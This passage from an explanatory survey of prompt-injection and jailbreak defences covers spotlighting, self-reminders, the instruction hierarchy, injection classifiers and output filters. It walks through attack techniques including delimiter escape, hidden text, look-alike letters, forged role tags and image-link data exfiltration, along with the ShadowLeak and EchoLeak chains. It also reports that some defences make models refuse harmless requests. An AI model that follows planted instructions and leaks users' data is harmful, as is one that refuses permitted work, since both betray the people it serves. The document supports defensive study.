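Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested such a warning in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They generated 1,000 documents, each with an injection that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack succeeded only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so a summary that mentioned the instruction counted as a failed attack. Without a defence, the attacks worked more than half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the warning made almost no difference. It helped more on an older model, text-davinci-003, though many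 attacks still succeeded.

Adding examples of injections and the right responses to them brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 5%. Hines and colleagues put little trust in that figure because the examples and the test attacks both came from tricks known at the time. The test may therefore overstate how well the examples protect against new attacks.

### Self-reminders

A self-reminder puts the standing instruction on both sides of the user's request. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful content before giving it the user's query, and added a similar reminder afterward. They had noticed that many jailbreaks put the model into a "mode" in which its rules don't apply. Stating the model's real role around the query might make the jailbreak's story less convincing.

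Researchers combined ten harmful requests with 58 jailbreaks, each of which had already worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. The reminder cut the average attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. On Vicuna, whose developers had put little emphasis on safety training, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%, so the reminder evidently depends on earlier safety training.

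*All in How You Ask for It* (2024), an outside test on GPT-3.5, found a smaller effect. A self-reminder reduced the success of handwritten jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but that of the automated attacker PAIR only from 72.8% to 67.2%. In Xie and colleagues' own tests, ChatGPT did about as well with the reminder as without it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but that may not hold for every model. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with a range of jailbreak defences that need no retraining, and found that such defences can make a model noticeably slower, less useful and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

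The reminder suits a case where a user asks the inbox assistant to write a scam email to everyone in the address book. It is poorly suited to the newsletter, because forwarding an invoice is an ordinary task for an assistant and a model can treat it as responsible behavior. The developer would have to reword the reminder to specify whose instructions count.

### Repeating the request

Sandwiching does this indirectly, by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. The assistant reads "summarise my unread mail", then the emails, then "summarise my unread mail" again. Injections often work by drawing the model away from its task, and after a long newsletter the original request may be thousands of tokens back. Each repetition adds only the length of the request, but an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls accumulates hundreds of copies unless the program deletes the old ones.

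Nasr and colleagues tested sandwiching and spotlighting on AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded above 95% of the time against both defenses. One injection that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of carrying out that request.

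### Spotlighting

Spotlighting is Hines and colleagues' name for three ways of changing the appearance of outside text to signal its source to the model. Each method includes an explanation in the system prompt.

Delimiters are symbols that the program puts before and after each email, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so the newsletter reads "Our^autumn^prices^are^here". The marker appears throughout a long email, not only at the start and end. Encoding converts the email to base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model sees apparent gibberish and has to decode it as it summarises, so the planted paragraph no longer looks like a request from the user.

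The results below are for summarising documents with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The undefended rate was between 50% and 60%, depending on the experiment.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | almost unchanged | not tested |
| Delimiters | about half the undefended rate | not tested |
| Datamarking | 3.1% | no loss on four benchmarks |
| Base64 encoding | 0.0% | large loss; little with GPT-4 |

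On question answering, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, because weaker ones make decoding mistakes.

They give no token counts, but rough arithmetic shows that the stronger forms of marking use more tokens. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, and the result contains none of the common words that a model reads as single tokens. A variant that Google tested for Gemini inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. A newsletter of 4,000 characters, normally about 1,000 tokens, would gain 500 markers.

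All three forms are weaker if the attacker knows about them. Anyone who knows the delimiter can write a closing one in the newsletter and continue outside it, which is why Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters at all. An injection without spaces would escape a datamarking program that only replaces spaces, so they suggest placing markers at random points and choosing a new marker for every prompt. If the marker has $k$ characters from an alphabet of $N$, the chance of guessing it is

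$$\frac{1}{N^k}$$

or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. With encoding, the choice of code matters. ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, is a bad one because shifting twice restores the original. An attacker could send the injection already shifted, and the program would turn it back into plain English. Base64 is harder to abuse in this way, since few legible emails would come out of it as readable orders.

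Nobody is sure why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues say they have no clear explanation but suspect that marked text ends up in a different region of the model's internal representations. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, concludes from experiments that the markers mainly break up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model, while mostly preserving the quality of summaries. If so, the model may just be failing to recognise familiar attack phrases, without having learned where the text came from, and an attacker could look for phrases that still work when broken up.

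The keyword attack was also easy to stop, and the models date from 2023. However, Nasr and colleagues say the version they broke uses delimiters, so their result may apply less to datamarking or encoding.

### Prompts tuned by optimisation

People wrote the wordings described so far. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduces Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), in which a program searches for 20 tokens that make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. The tokens needn't make sense to a human reader. The developer adds them after the user's input, so the model reads them last.

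The search resembles adversarial training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and only the suffix $p$ changes:

$$\min_p\; L_{\text{safe}}(x^*,p), \qquad x^*=\arg\min_{x\in A} L_{\text{adv}}(x,p)$$

Here $A$ is the set of jailbroken versions of a request. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model is likely to comply, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when it is likely to refuse. The program picks the jailbreak that works best against the current suffix, then uses gradients to find token swaps that make a refusal more likely. Zhou and colleagues ran 500 steps on Llama-2-7B with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, reselecting the jailbreaks every 50 steps.

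The suffix also worked on other models. On the benchmark JailbreakBench, it cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 50% to 6%, and gradient attacks failed every time on all six models. On HarmBench, which has a wider range of harmful requests, the average success rate of six attacks on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, even though PAIR was one of the attacks used to train the suffix, so much of the gain on JailbreakBench didn't carry over. Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO with adaptive attacks in over 95% of cases.

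RPO adds 20 tokens to each prompt, and finding the suffix takes a few hours of computing. GPT-4's score for conversation fell from 9.32 to 9.20 out of 10 and Vicuna's from 6.57 to 5.96, while scores on factual knowledge hardly changed. Models sometimes mentioned the strange suffix in their answers, mainly when the request was short. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) optimise a prefix in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues say that RPO doesn't cover agents. A suffix that encourages refusal would also be a doubtful choice for the inbox assistant, since the user still wants the summary.

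### Training the model to rank its instructions

A marker is only a token or two, and its effect depends on how the model was trained to treat it. A caret between words has no particular meaning until the system prompt explains it, and that explanation is just more text, which instructions in a newsletter the model reads can compete with. The instruction hierarchy is an attempt to train the model to rank instructions by role, so that role tags affect which instructions it follows.

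Two years before GPT-Red, some of the same OpenAI researchers proposed ranking instructions by source in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user and then tool results. Under their proposal, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it otherwise. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

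The training data covered both instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. For the first kind, a program split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of priority. The model was trained to write the same poem it would write for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For injections, an attacker model planted instructions in search results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to give the answer it would have given without them.

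Wallace and colleagues reported that training improved robustness by up to 63% on attacks like those in the training data and by up to 34% on kinds they had left out, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Training also far outperformed a system prompt that spelled out the same ranking, which is direct evidence that stating the rules is no substitute for training a model to follow them. The trained model kept its general abilities, but it refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and more innocent questions about its own system prompt. Wallace and colleagues expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

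OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the four-level ranking precisely. Start with $B_0$, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranking. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

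Suppose the developer forbids sending attachments to addresses that the user hasn't named, the user asks for a summary, and the newsletter contains an instruction to forward the invoice. No response can follow both the developer's rule and the newsletter's instruction, so the assistant should ignore the newsletter's instruction. Without the developer's rule, though, the formula would allow the assistant to write the summary and forward the invoice too. The 2024 version avoided this by treating unrelated instructions as conflicts and training the model never to obey instructions in a tool result. That is safer, but awkward for a user who asks the assistant to work through an emailed to-do list.

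Guo and colleagues train the model on easy tasks, such as leaving out a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that failures come from following the wrong instruction rather than from the difficulty of the task. A short program can check the answers. During reinforcement learning, an attacker model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model in training and revises it. In some tasks, the model fails if it refuses a request that only looks forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer has said is not confidential.

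The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its resistance to OpenAI's own fixed set of injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, although the training tasks were mostly simple text rules. Paid red-teamers who could revise their attacks succeeded in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. Its maths and science scores held steady, but its win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users liked its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving the tasks that penalise refusal out of the training made the model slightly more robust and much less helpful.

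*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gives the model two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce a right and a wrong answer without human labelling.

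Tagging mistakes are more dangerous when a model respects role tags. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once a program gives outside text a privileged tag, the model's training increases that text's influence. If the inbox program pastes the newsletter into the user's message, the hierarchy gives an attacker's text in the newsletter the same priority as the user's. An attacker can also exploit this training by forging tags inside a tool result.

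### Why the system prompt can't keep a secret

Developers sometimes put passwords, access keys or confidential business rules in the system prompt, along with an instruction never to reveal them. But the model has to read the system prompt to follow it, and it can repeat, translate or summarise anything it reads. Only the model's tendency to obey that instruction over conflicting ones keeps the information secret.

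Perez and Ribeiro extracted prompts from GPT-3 in 2022, and Wallace and colleagues still described extraction as straightforward in 2024, even from models instructed not to reveal their prompts. In their example, an email assistant recites its instructions and list of tools to a user who asks for them. Their largest gain, the 63%, was in resisting such requests. They counted a system prompt as leaked if the reply contained more than half of its distinct words, so a model could pass the test and still reveal the prompt's most sensitive line. They tested passwords separately.

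Newer models do better. GPT-5-Mini resisted 98% to 99% of attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to coax a password out of a model, even before Guo and colleagues trained it. The trained model resisted 91% of attacks from Tensor Trust, a similar game, when the rule came from the developer. These attacks were fixed and did not adapt to the model, and a single successful attack is enough to reveal a password.

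A leaked system prompt also helps an attacker plan the next attack, because it reveals the names of the tools, the wording of the warning and the delimiters. Hines and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that the attacker has read the whole prompt. A marker that changes with every prompt still works after a leak, because the leaked one is no longer in use. The key to the mail server belongs in the program that carries out the tool calls, outside the model's context.

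### Why developers use them anyway

Warnings, reminders and markers take an afternoon to add, and they work with models that the developer can't retrain. They also stop many careless attacks. The injections that Google found on the open web were mostly crude, and a sender who posts the same newsletter to thousands of people can't adapt it to each assistant. A defence that blocks fixed attacks 99% of the time is worth a few hundred extra tokens in the prompt against that kind of sender.

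Standing instructions and markers do little to hinder a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat these defences and the kinds that worked on the same models without them, so attackers apparently don't need new kinds of attack.

The benefit also depends on the model, and it may shrink as models improve. Guo and colleagues tested several measures, including sandwiching and restating the hierarchy in the system prompt, on GPT-5-Mini before and after its training. Most of the measures made the untrained model more robust, and sandwiching reduced its capability only slightly. On the trained model, small gains in robustness came with a greater loss of capability, and some measures reduced both. A developer who moves the inbox assistant to a newer model should therefore test it with and without the old reminders.

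## Input filters: cleaning and screening what the agent reads

Reminders and markers leave the planted paragraph in the prompt and rely on the model to treat it properly. Input filters act before the model reads the newsletter, and there are two types, sanitisation and detection. Sanitisation removes what the task doesn't need from every document, suspicious or not. Detection checks each document for suspicious content, then passes it on, blocks it or raises an alarm.

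### Cleaning the text

A user sees an email as the mail program displays it, but an assistant usually receives the underlying text, which can include content the user can't see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that take up no space on the screen, and an attacker can use some of them to spell out whole sentences. A sanitiser can safely delete most of these, but a filter for an international mailbox has to keep a few, because invisible joining characters hold some emoji together and shape words in Persian and Hindi.

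Attackers can also hide text written in ordinary letters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's open-source guardrail software, gives the examples of white text on a white background in a PDF and a comment in a travel site's code. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV to get a recruiter's system to approve it. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so removing hidden text would have eliminated most of them.

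To do this properly, the sanitiser has to work out what a browser would show. A crude converter keeps all the words but strips out the formatting, including the styling that hid the paragraph, so the paragraph becomes normal text. This may partly explain why models in the same study complied more often when they received plain text.

Look-alike letters mainly interfere with detection. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", so a program searching for a suspicious word will miss it if the attacker has swapped one letter. Unicode's standard normalisation turns decorative and full-width letters into plain ones, but it leaves Cyrillic alone because it is a real alphabet. The sanitiser therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes, but applying it to a genuine Russian email would garble the text. One solution is to run the detector on a normalised copy and give the agent the original.

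Links and images are active markup, meaning they do something when a program displays them. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes an attack in which the assistant summarises a week's calendar, as the user asked, and copies a link with harmless-looking wording from one entry into the summary, where the user clicks it. The assistant never takes a forbidden action. The paper recommends stripping active markup from tool results before the model summarises them, and showing web addresses as plain text.

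The most thorough form of cleaning is to pass on only the fields that a task needs. If the user asks which suppliers wrote this week, the program can give the model only the senders and dates, so the newsletter's text never reaches it. A field that the program has parsed as a date or a sum of money cannot hold a sentence. But a summary needs the body of the message, and none of these steps removes the planted paragraph if it is written in plain, visible English.

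### Why a program can't escape an instruction

Web programmers also clean text by escaping it. A quotation mark can end a piece of data in a database command, so the program puts an extra character in front of any quotation mark that a visitor types, which makes the database treat the mark as an ordinary character. This works because the database language has a fixed grammar in which only a few characters can end the data and begin a command.

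Besides SQL injection, David C compares prompt injection with cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets code into a web page that other people open, and buffer overflows, where data spills into memory that the computer then runs as code. In all three cases the machine processes data and instructions differently, so programmers can build a fix that enforces the difference. Some ARM processors, for instance, tag memory according to its purpose. To a language model, however, the sentence about forwarding the invoice consists of the same kind of tokens as the sentence about autumn prices. StruQ's filter can delete imitations of its own dividers, which is a real equivalent of escaping, but it protects only the dividers.

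David C advises developers to be wary of using a list of forbidden phrases instead, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. He is also suspicious of products that claim to stop prompt injection and prefers suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it. He does see value in watching for attempts, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and a developer who logs the agent's inputs and failed tool calls may notice the early tries.

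### How a classifier scores a document

Instead of a phrase list, most detectors use a classifier, a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each document $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the program flags the document if

$$s(x)\ge\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks and flags more harmless mail. Google Cloud's Model Armor, a hosted filter, gives customers a similar choice by letting them set how confident the service must be before it acts. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

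Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both are far smaller than the models that run agents. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested them, along with the original Prompt Guard, on a private collection of attacks and harmless prompts from sources they had not used in training. They then machine-translated the collection into eight more languages.

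| Classifier | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms, English | AUC, English | AUC, multilingual | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.980 | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. By this measure, the original Prompt Guard is slightly better in English than the larger of its successors, yet it caught only a fifth of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. For developers comparing filters, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate they can accept is more useful.

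Meta also made the task easier between versions. Prompt Guard 1 was meant to flag any text that might divert an agent from its goal, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this caused too many false alarms when the classifier had no information about the user's intentions. For example, a request to forward an invoice is normal from a colleague but an attack in a stranger's newsletter. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only explicit tricks, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or imitations of a model's special tokens. The 97.5% figure refers to tricks of that kind, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier detects a politely worded attack in a newsletter.

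LlamaFirewall's classifier, Prompt Guard 2, scans the user's messages and tool outputs, and the program drops a flagged page before the agent's model reads it. Meta, which uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, tested the classifier on logs of ten models attempting AgentDojo's tasks. The 86M version cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. All the attacks used the same "important message" wording, and Chennabasappa and colleagues say the classifier may not be enough against more varied ones. Because the test replayed logs, it also couldn't measure whether an agent would have finished the user's task after losing the flagged page.

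### Harmless words that raise alarms

Attacks often contain words such as "ignore", and a classifier trained on attacks may learn to flag text for those words alone. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for this called NotInject. They found words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in ordinary requests, and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three of the remaining words.

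Four open classifiers, including the original Prompt Guard, each classified fewer than 60% of the NotInject sentences correctly. All the sentences are harmless, so each classifier had a false-alarm rate above 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of the four flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Two other guards, Llama Guard 3 and the commercial LakeraGuard, did much better on NotInject but missed too many real attacks. The sentences are deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rate on everyday mail should be much lower, but suppliers do tell customers that they can ignore a reminder or cancel an order, and those emails could also trigger false alarms.

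Li and Liu then trained their own classifier, now known as PIGuard, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. To find its biases, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single fragment of a word can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was a false trigger. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens and added the texts to the training data. The finished classifier averaged more than 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject. That was similar to GPT-4o, a far larger model, and 30.8% better than the next best open classifier. The comparison may favor PIGuard, however, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and the NotInject sentences in much the same way.

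Tests with agents have given conflicting results on how many harmless documents PIGuard blocks. In the *AutoDojo* test, DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard failed more than a third of the ordinary tasks it could complete without it. He et al. saw no such loss with Qwen3-4B, which completed 60 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without the filter and 62 with it. The two tests used different models and may have handled flagged text differently. Developers would do better to count the false alarms on their own users' mail than to rely on either figure.

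### When almost every document is harmless

A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless documents than malicious ones, because harmless documents are so much more common. Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier detects 95% of attacks. In a million documents, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged documents, or 0.94%, are malicious.

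In general, if $b$ is the share of documents that are malicious (the base rate), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged documents that are malicious is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Better detection hardly helps, because 99% of the classifier's alarms would be false even if it caught every attack. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot. At a rate of 0.01%, almost half of the flagged documents would be malicious. The base rate of attacks matters just as much. If someone is targeting a company and one email in 100 is an attack, about half of the flagged emails are real attacks even with a 1% false-alarm rate.

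With the original numbers, a user who gets 100 emails a day has one false alarm a day and one attack every 100 days. If the user has to review each alarm, they will have dismissed about a hundred false ones by the time a real one appears, and may well dismiss that one too. If the filter silently blocks flagged messages, the user loses one legitimate email a day.

Long documents make false alarms more likely. Small classifiers typically read about 512 tokens at a time, so the program must split a long report into pieces and score each one. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per piece, a harmless report of 40 pieces has about a 33% chance of setting off at least one alarm, if the pieces are independent.

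One remedy is a second, slower check on flagged documents only. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would catch about 90% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since different models tend to mistake the same sentences for orders. Another option is to respond more mildly to a flag. For example, the assistant could still summarise a flagged newsletter, but without access to the forwarding tool.

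### Losing the whole document

Blocking can remove content the user needs, even when the detector correctly flags an injection. The newsletter contains autumn prices as well as the planted paragraph, and the user asked for a summary of the whole inbox, including the newsletter. In tests by He and colleagues, the detectors discarded the entire tool result that contained the injection. If the mail tool returns forty messages in one result, such a detector would discard all forty because of one planted paragraph.

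He and colleagues put Prompt Guard in front of Qwen3-4B and ran the fixed attack with imitated chat markers. The attack success rate fell from 46.19% to 0.24%, about as low as any filter in the test achieved, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks. Without a filter, it finished 31.90% under the same attack, and a copy trained with PIPETTE to ignore injections finished 58.10%.

With the other attacks, too, the agent finished fewer of the users' tasks when Prompt Guard caught the attack more reliably. The filter stopped two older wordings completely, but the agent finished under 20% of the tasks. Against the "important message" attack and a variant tailored to the agent's tools, the filter let through 20.0% and 31.2% of attacks, respectively, and the agent finished over 36% of the tasks.

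A developer can limit the damage by scoring each message separately, so that the assistant loses one newsletter instead of the whole inbox. Removing only the suspicious passage would keep more of the text, but the program has to find where the injection begins and ends, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. In either case, the assistant should tell the user what it left out.

### Detectors that test a model's behaviour

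A classifier judges how a text looks. DataSentinel and MELON, both from 2025, instead test what the text does to a model.

DataSentinel gives a separate model a hidden task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret code word while ignoring the text that follows, and then appends the text to be screened, such as a newsletter. If the model returns the code word, the text has not diverted it, and the program passes the text on to the real assistant. If the code word is missing, something in the text has probably diverted the model, and the program raises an alarm. DataSentinel trains the checking model to be unusually easy to divert, so that it reveals injections a robust model would ignore. This training alternates with a search for injections that the checking model would fail to reveal.

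MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the same tool results but a neutral task in place of the user's request. It then compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the assistant tries to forward the invoice in both, the instruction must have come from the mail, because the second run didn't include the user's request, and the program blocks the call. MELON relies on the model's proposed actions, so it is an input filter only in the sense that it looks for injections in the input.

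He and colleagues compared all four detectors on Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of figures are averages over five fixed attacks, each run on 420 AgentDojo pairs. The times are averages for ordinary tasks in the fastest and slowest of the four environments.

| Detector | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility | Seconds per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | 3.5–7.7 |
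| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | 4.2–8.8 |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 4.8–9.2 |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% | 15.5–43.8 |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% | 8.9–21.2 |

Under attack, the agent finished fewer of the users' tasks with any of the detectors than with no protection. PIGuard and MELON stopped the most attacks on AgentDojo but let more through on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. DataSentinel did poorly and was slow. One likely weakness is that the model it uses for screening has no invoices and no forwarding tool, so an instruction to forward an invoice may not distract it. The model would then return the code word as asked, and the newsletter would pass the filter.

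With MELON, the agent failed 7 of the 60 ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. He et al. suggest that MELON blocks legitimate tool calls that depend on what the agent has read. If a user asks the assistant to work through an emailed to-do list, the assistant may make the same calls in both runs because the instructions come from the list. MELON should also have trouble when an attacker only redirects something the user requested. For example, if the user wants the invoice sent to the accountant, the newsletter could supply a false address for the accountant. In the second run, nobody has asked for anything to be sent, so there may be no matching call to reveal the attack.

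### Instructions that look like ordinary business

Dingeto and Leeney of the integration company StackOne built AgentRedBench around such redirections. Its 215 scenarios cover 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each scenario, the user's request leaves a detail unspecified, and the attacker's text supplies it in the style of an office notice. In one, the user asks for a summary to be sent to a customer's account owner, and a false note in the customer record gives a new address for such summaries. Successful attacks change a message's recipient or content, or plant a link in the agent's reply. Attacks that would have broken an explicit limit set by the user, such as a request to update only the description, succeeded at most 2% of the time.

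Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a new injection for each run, with up to five attempts and feedback on why the last one failed. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. These rates overstate the general risk because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. They attribute the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet to safety training, but part of it must come from choosing scenarios that Haiku had failed.

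Existing detectors caught little of this kind of text. On 133 attacks from four services set aside for testing, the small version of Prompt Guard 2 caught none, which fits its narrow scope. A classifier from the company Protect AI caught 9.8% but also flagged 13.6% of harmless tool results.

Dingeto and Leeney trained their own classifier, AgentRedGuard, on tool results from the benchmark, using 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless examples. It caught 132 of the 133 attacks and flagged none of 110 realistic harmless results and one of 404 artificial ones. It takes about 39 milliseconds per result on an ordinary processor. They also took attacks that had worked on three agents and replayed the same texts with the guard on and off:

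| Agent's model | Scenarios | ASR, guard off | ASR, guard on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 163 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 154 | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 174 | 87.9% | 10.9% |

This is good evidence that training on tool results matters, since the older guards were trained mostly on chats, but it is weaker evidence of how AgentRedGuard would do against a real attacker. StackOne's own researchers ran the test, and the attacker could not revise its texts to get past the guard. Dingeto and Leeney say that the attacks share surface features, such as audit-log labels and references to compliance addresses, which a small classifier can detect without much understanding. An attacker who writes differently would avoid some of these features. Detection fell modestly, to 85.5% on attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which had supplied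 training examples, and to between 82% and 89% on types of attack left out of training. However, all of these attacks were still written by language models for the same benchmark.

The false-alarm figure is also uncertain because the test was small. With no false alarms in 110 documents, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%, as Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge. If one document in 10,000 is malicious, a developer would want a rate below about 0.01%, and confirming that would take roughly 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

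### Other languages, images and unfamiliar wording

A small classifier's language coverage is limited by its base model. The 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 did worse on the translated attacks than on the English ones, and Chennabasappa and colleagues think this is probably because its base model had no multilingual training. The model running the agent can usually process many languages, so an attacker can write in one that the filter handles poorly. Machine translations of English attacks are also a fairly easy test, since they keep the structure of the originals.

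Wording causes a similar mismatch. An agent's model can follow an instruction written in rhyme, in code or in fragments spread over several emails, while a classifier that reads one piece at a time may not detect it. Meta changed how Prompt Guard 2 splits text into tokens so that extra spaces and broken-up words are less likely to evade detection. This blocks some simple disguises, but it doesn't help with instructions worded unlike any of the training examples.

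LlamaFirewall handles only text, and Meta lists images and audio as future work. An assistant that operates a computer through screenshots receives the newsletter as a picture, so another program would have to extract the words before a text classifier could score them. That program might miss faint or tiny words that the agent's model may still be able to read.

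## Output filters and the prevention of data leaks

If an input filter misses a planted newsletter paragraph that tells the agent to forward an invoice, the invoice is still safe until the program carries out the model's output. An output filter checks the model's reply and proposed tool calls before that happens. It can look for the leak rather than the planted instruction, so clever wording in the newsletter doesn't help the attacker evade it. But the filter has to cover every way data can leave the agent, not just the forwarding tool.

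### How data gets out

The agent's reply can leak data directly if outsiders can read it, for instance in a shared chat channel. If only the user reads it, links are the main danger. A web address can contain extra text after the name of the site, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If a manipulated agent puts the user's bank details into a link to the attacker's site and the user clicks on it, the attacker can read the details in the site's log. If the address belongs to an image, the user doesn't need to click, because many programs load images as soon as they display a message.

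Chat apps such as Slack and Discord fetch posted links to show a title and picture. Willison (2024) points out that if a link points to an attacker's server, this preview sends the server the address, including any private data in it. The security company PromptArmor reports the same problem with agents used through messaging apps, and found OpenClaw on Telegram exposed by default.

An agent's tool calls can leak data before it replies. An agent with a browser can open a web address that contains the data, or type the data into a search box. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and open an attacker's web address with that data in it. The request came from the provider's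 servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. The attack was a demonstration, and the flaw was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August.

Files and messages are the most obvious routes for a leak. Besides forwarding the invoice, the assistant could save it in a folder shared with outsiders or copy the bank details into a calendar invitation.

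### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security developed it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so an attacker had to find another way out for the data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public reports as a series of failed checks:

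1. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the attacker's email, which read like an ordinary request to the employee.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the program retrieved the email and put it in the same prompt as internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions in it and wrote an address containing confidential data.
3. An output filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
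4. Copilot presented the address as an image, so the employee's program tried to load it without a click.
5. The program could load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, including the attacker's.

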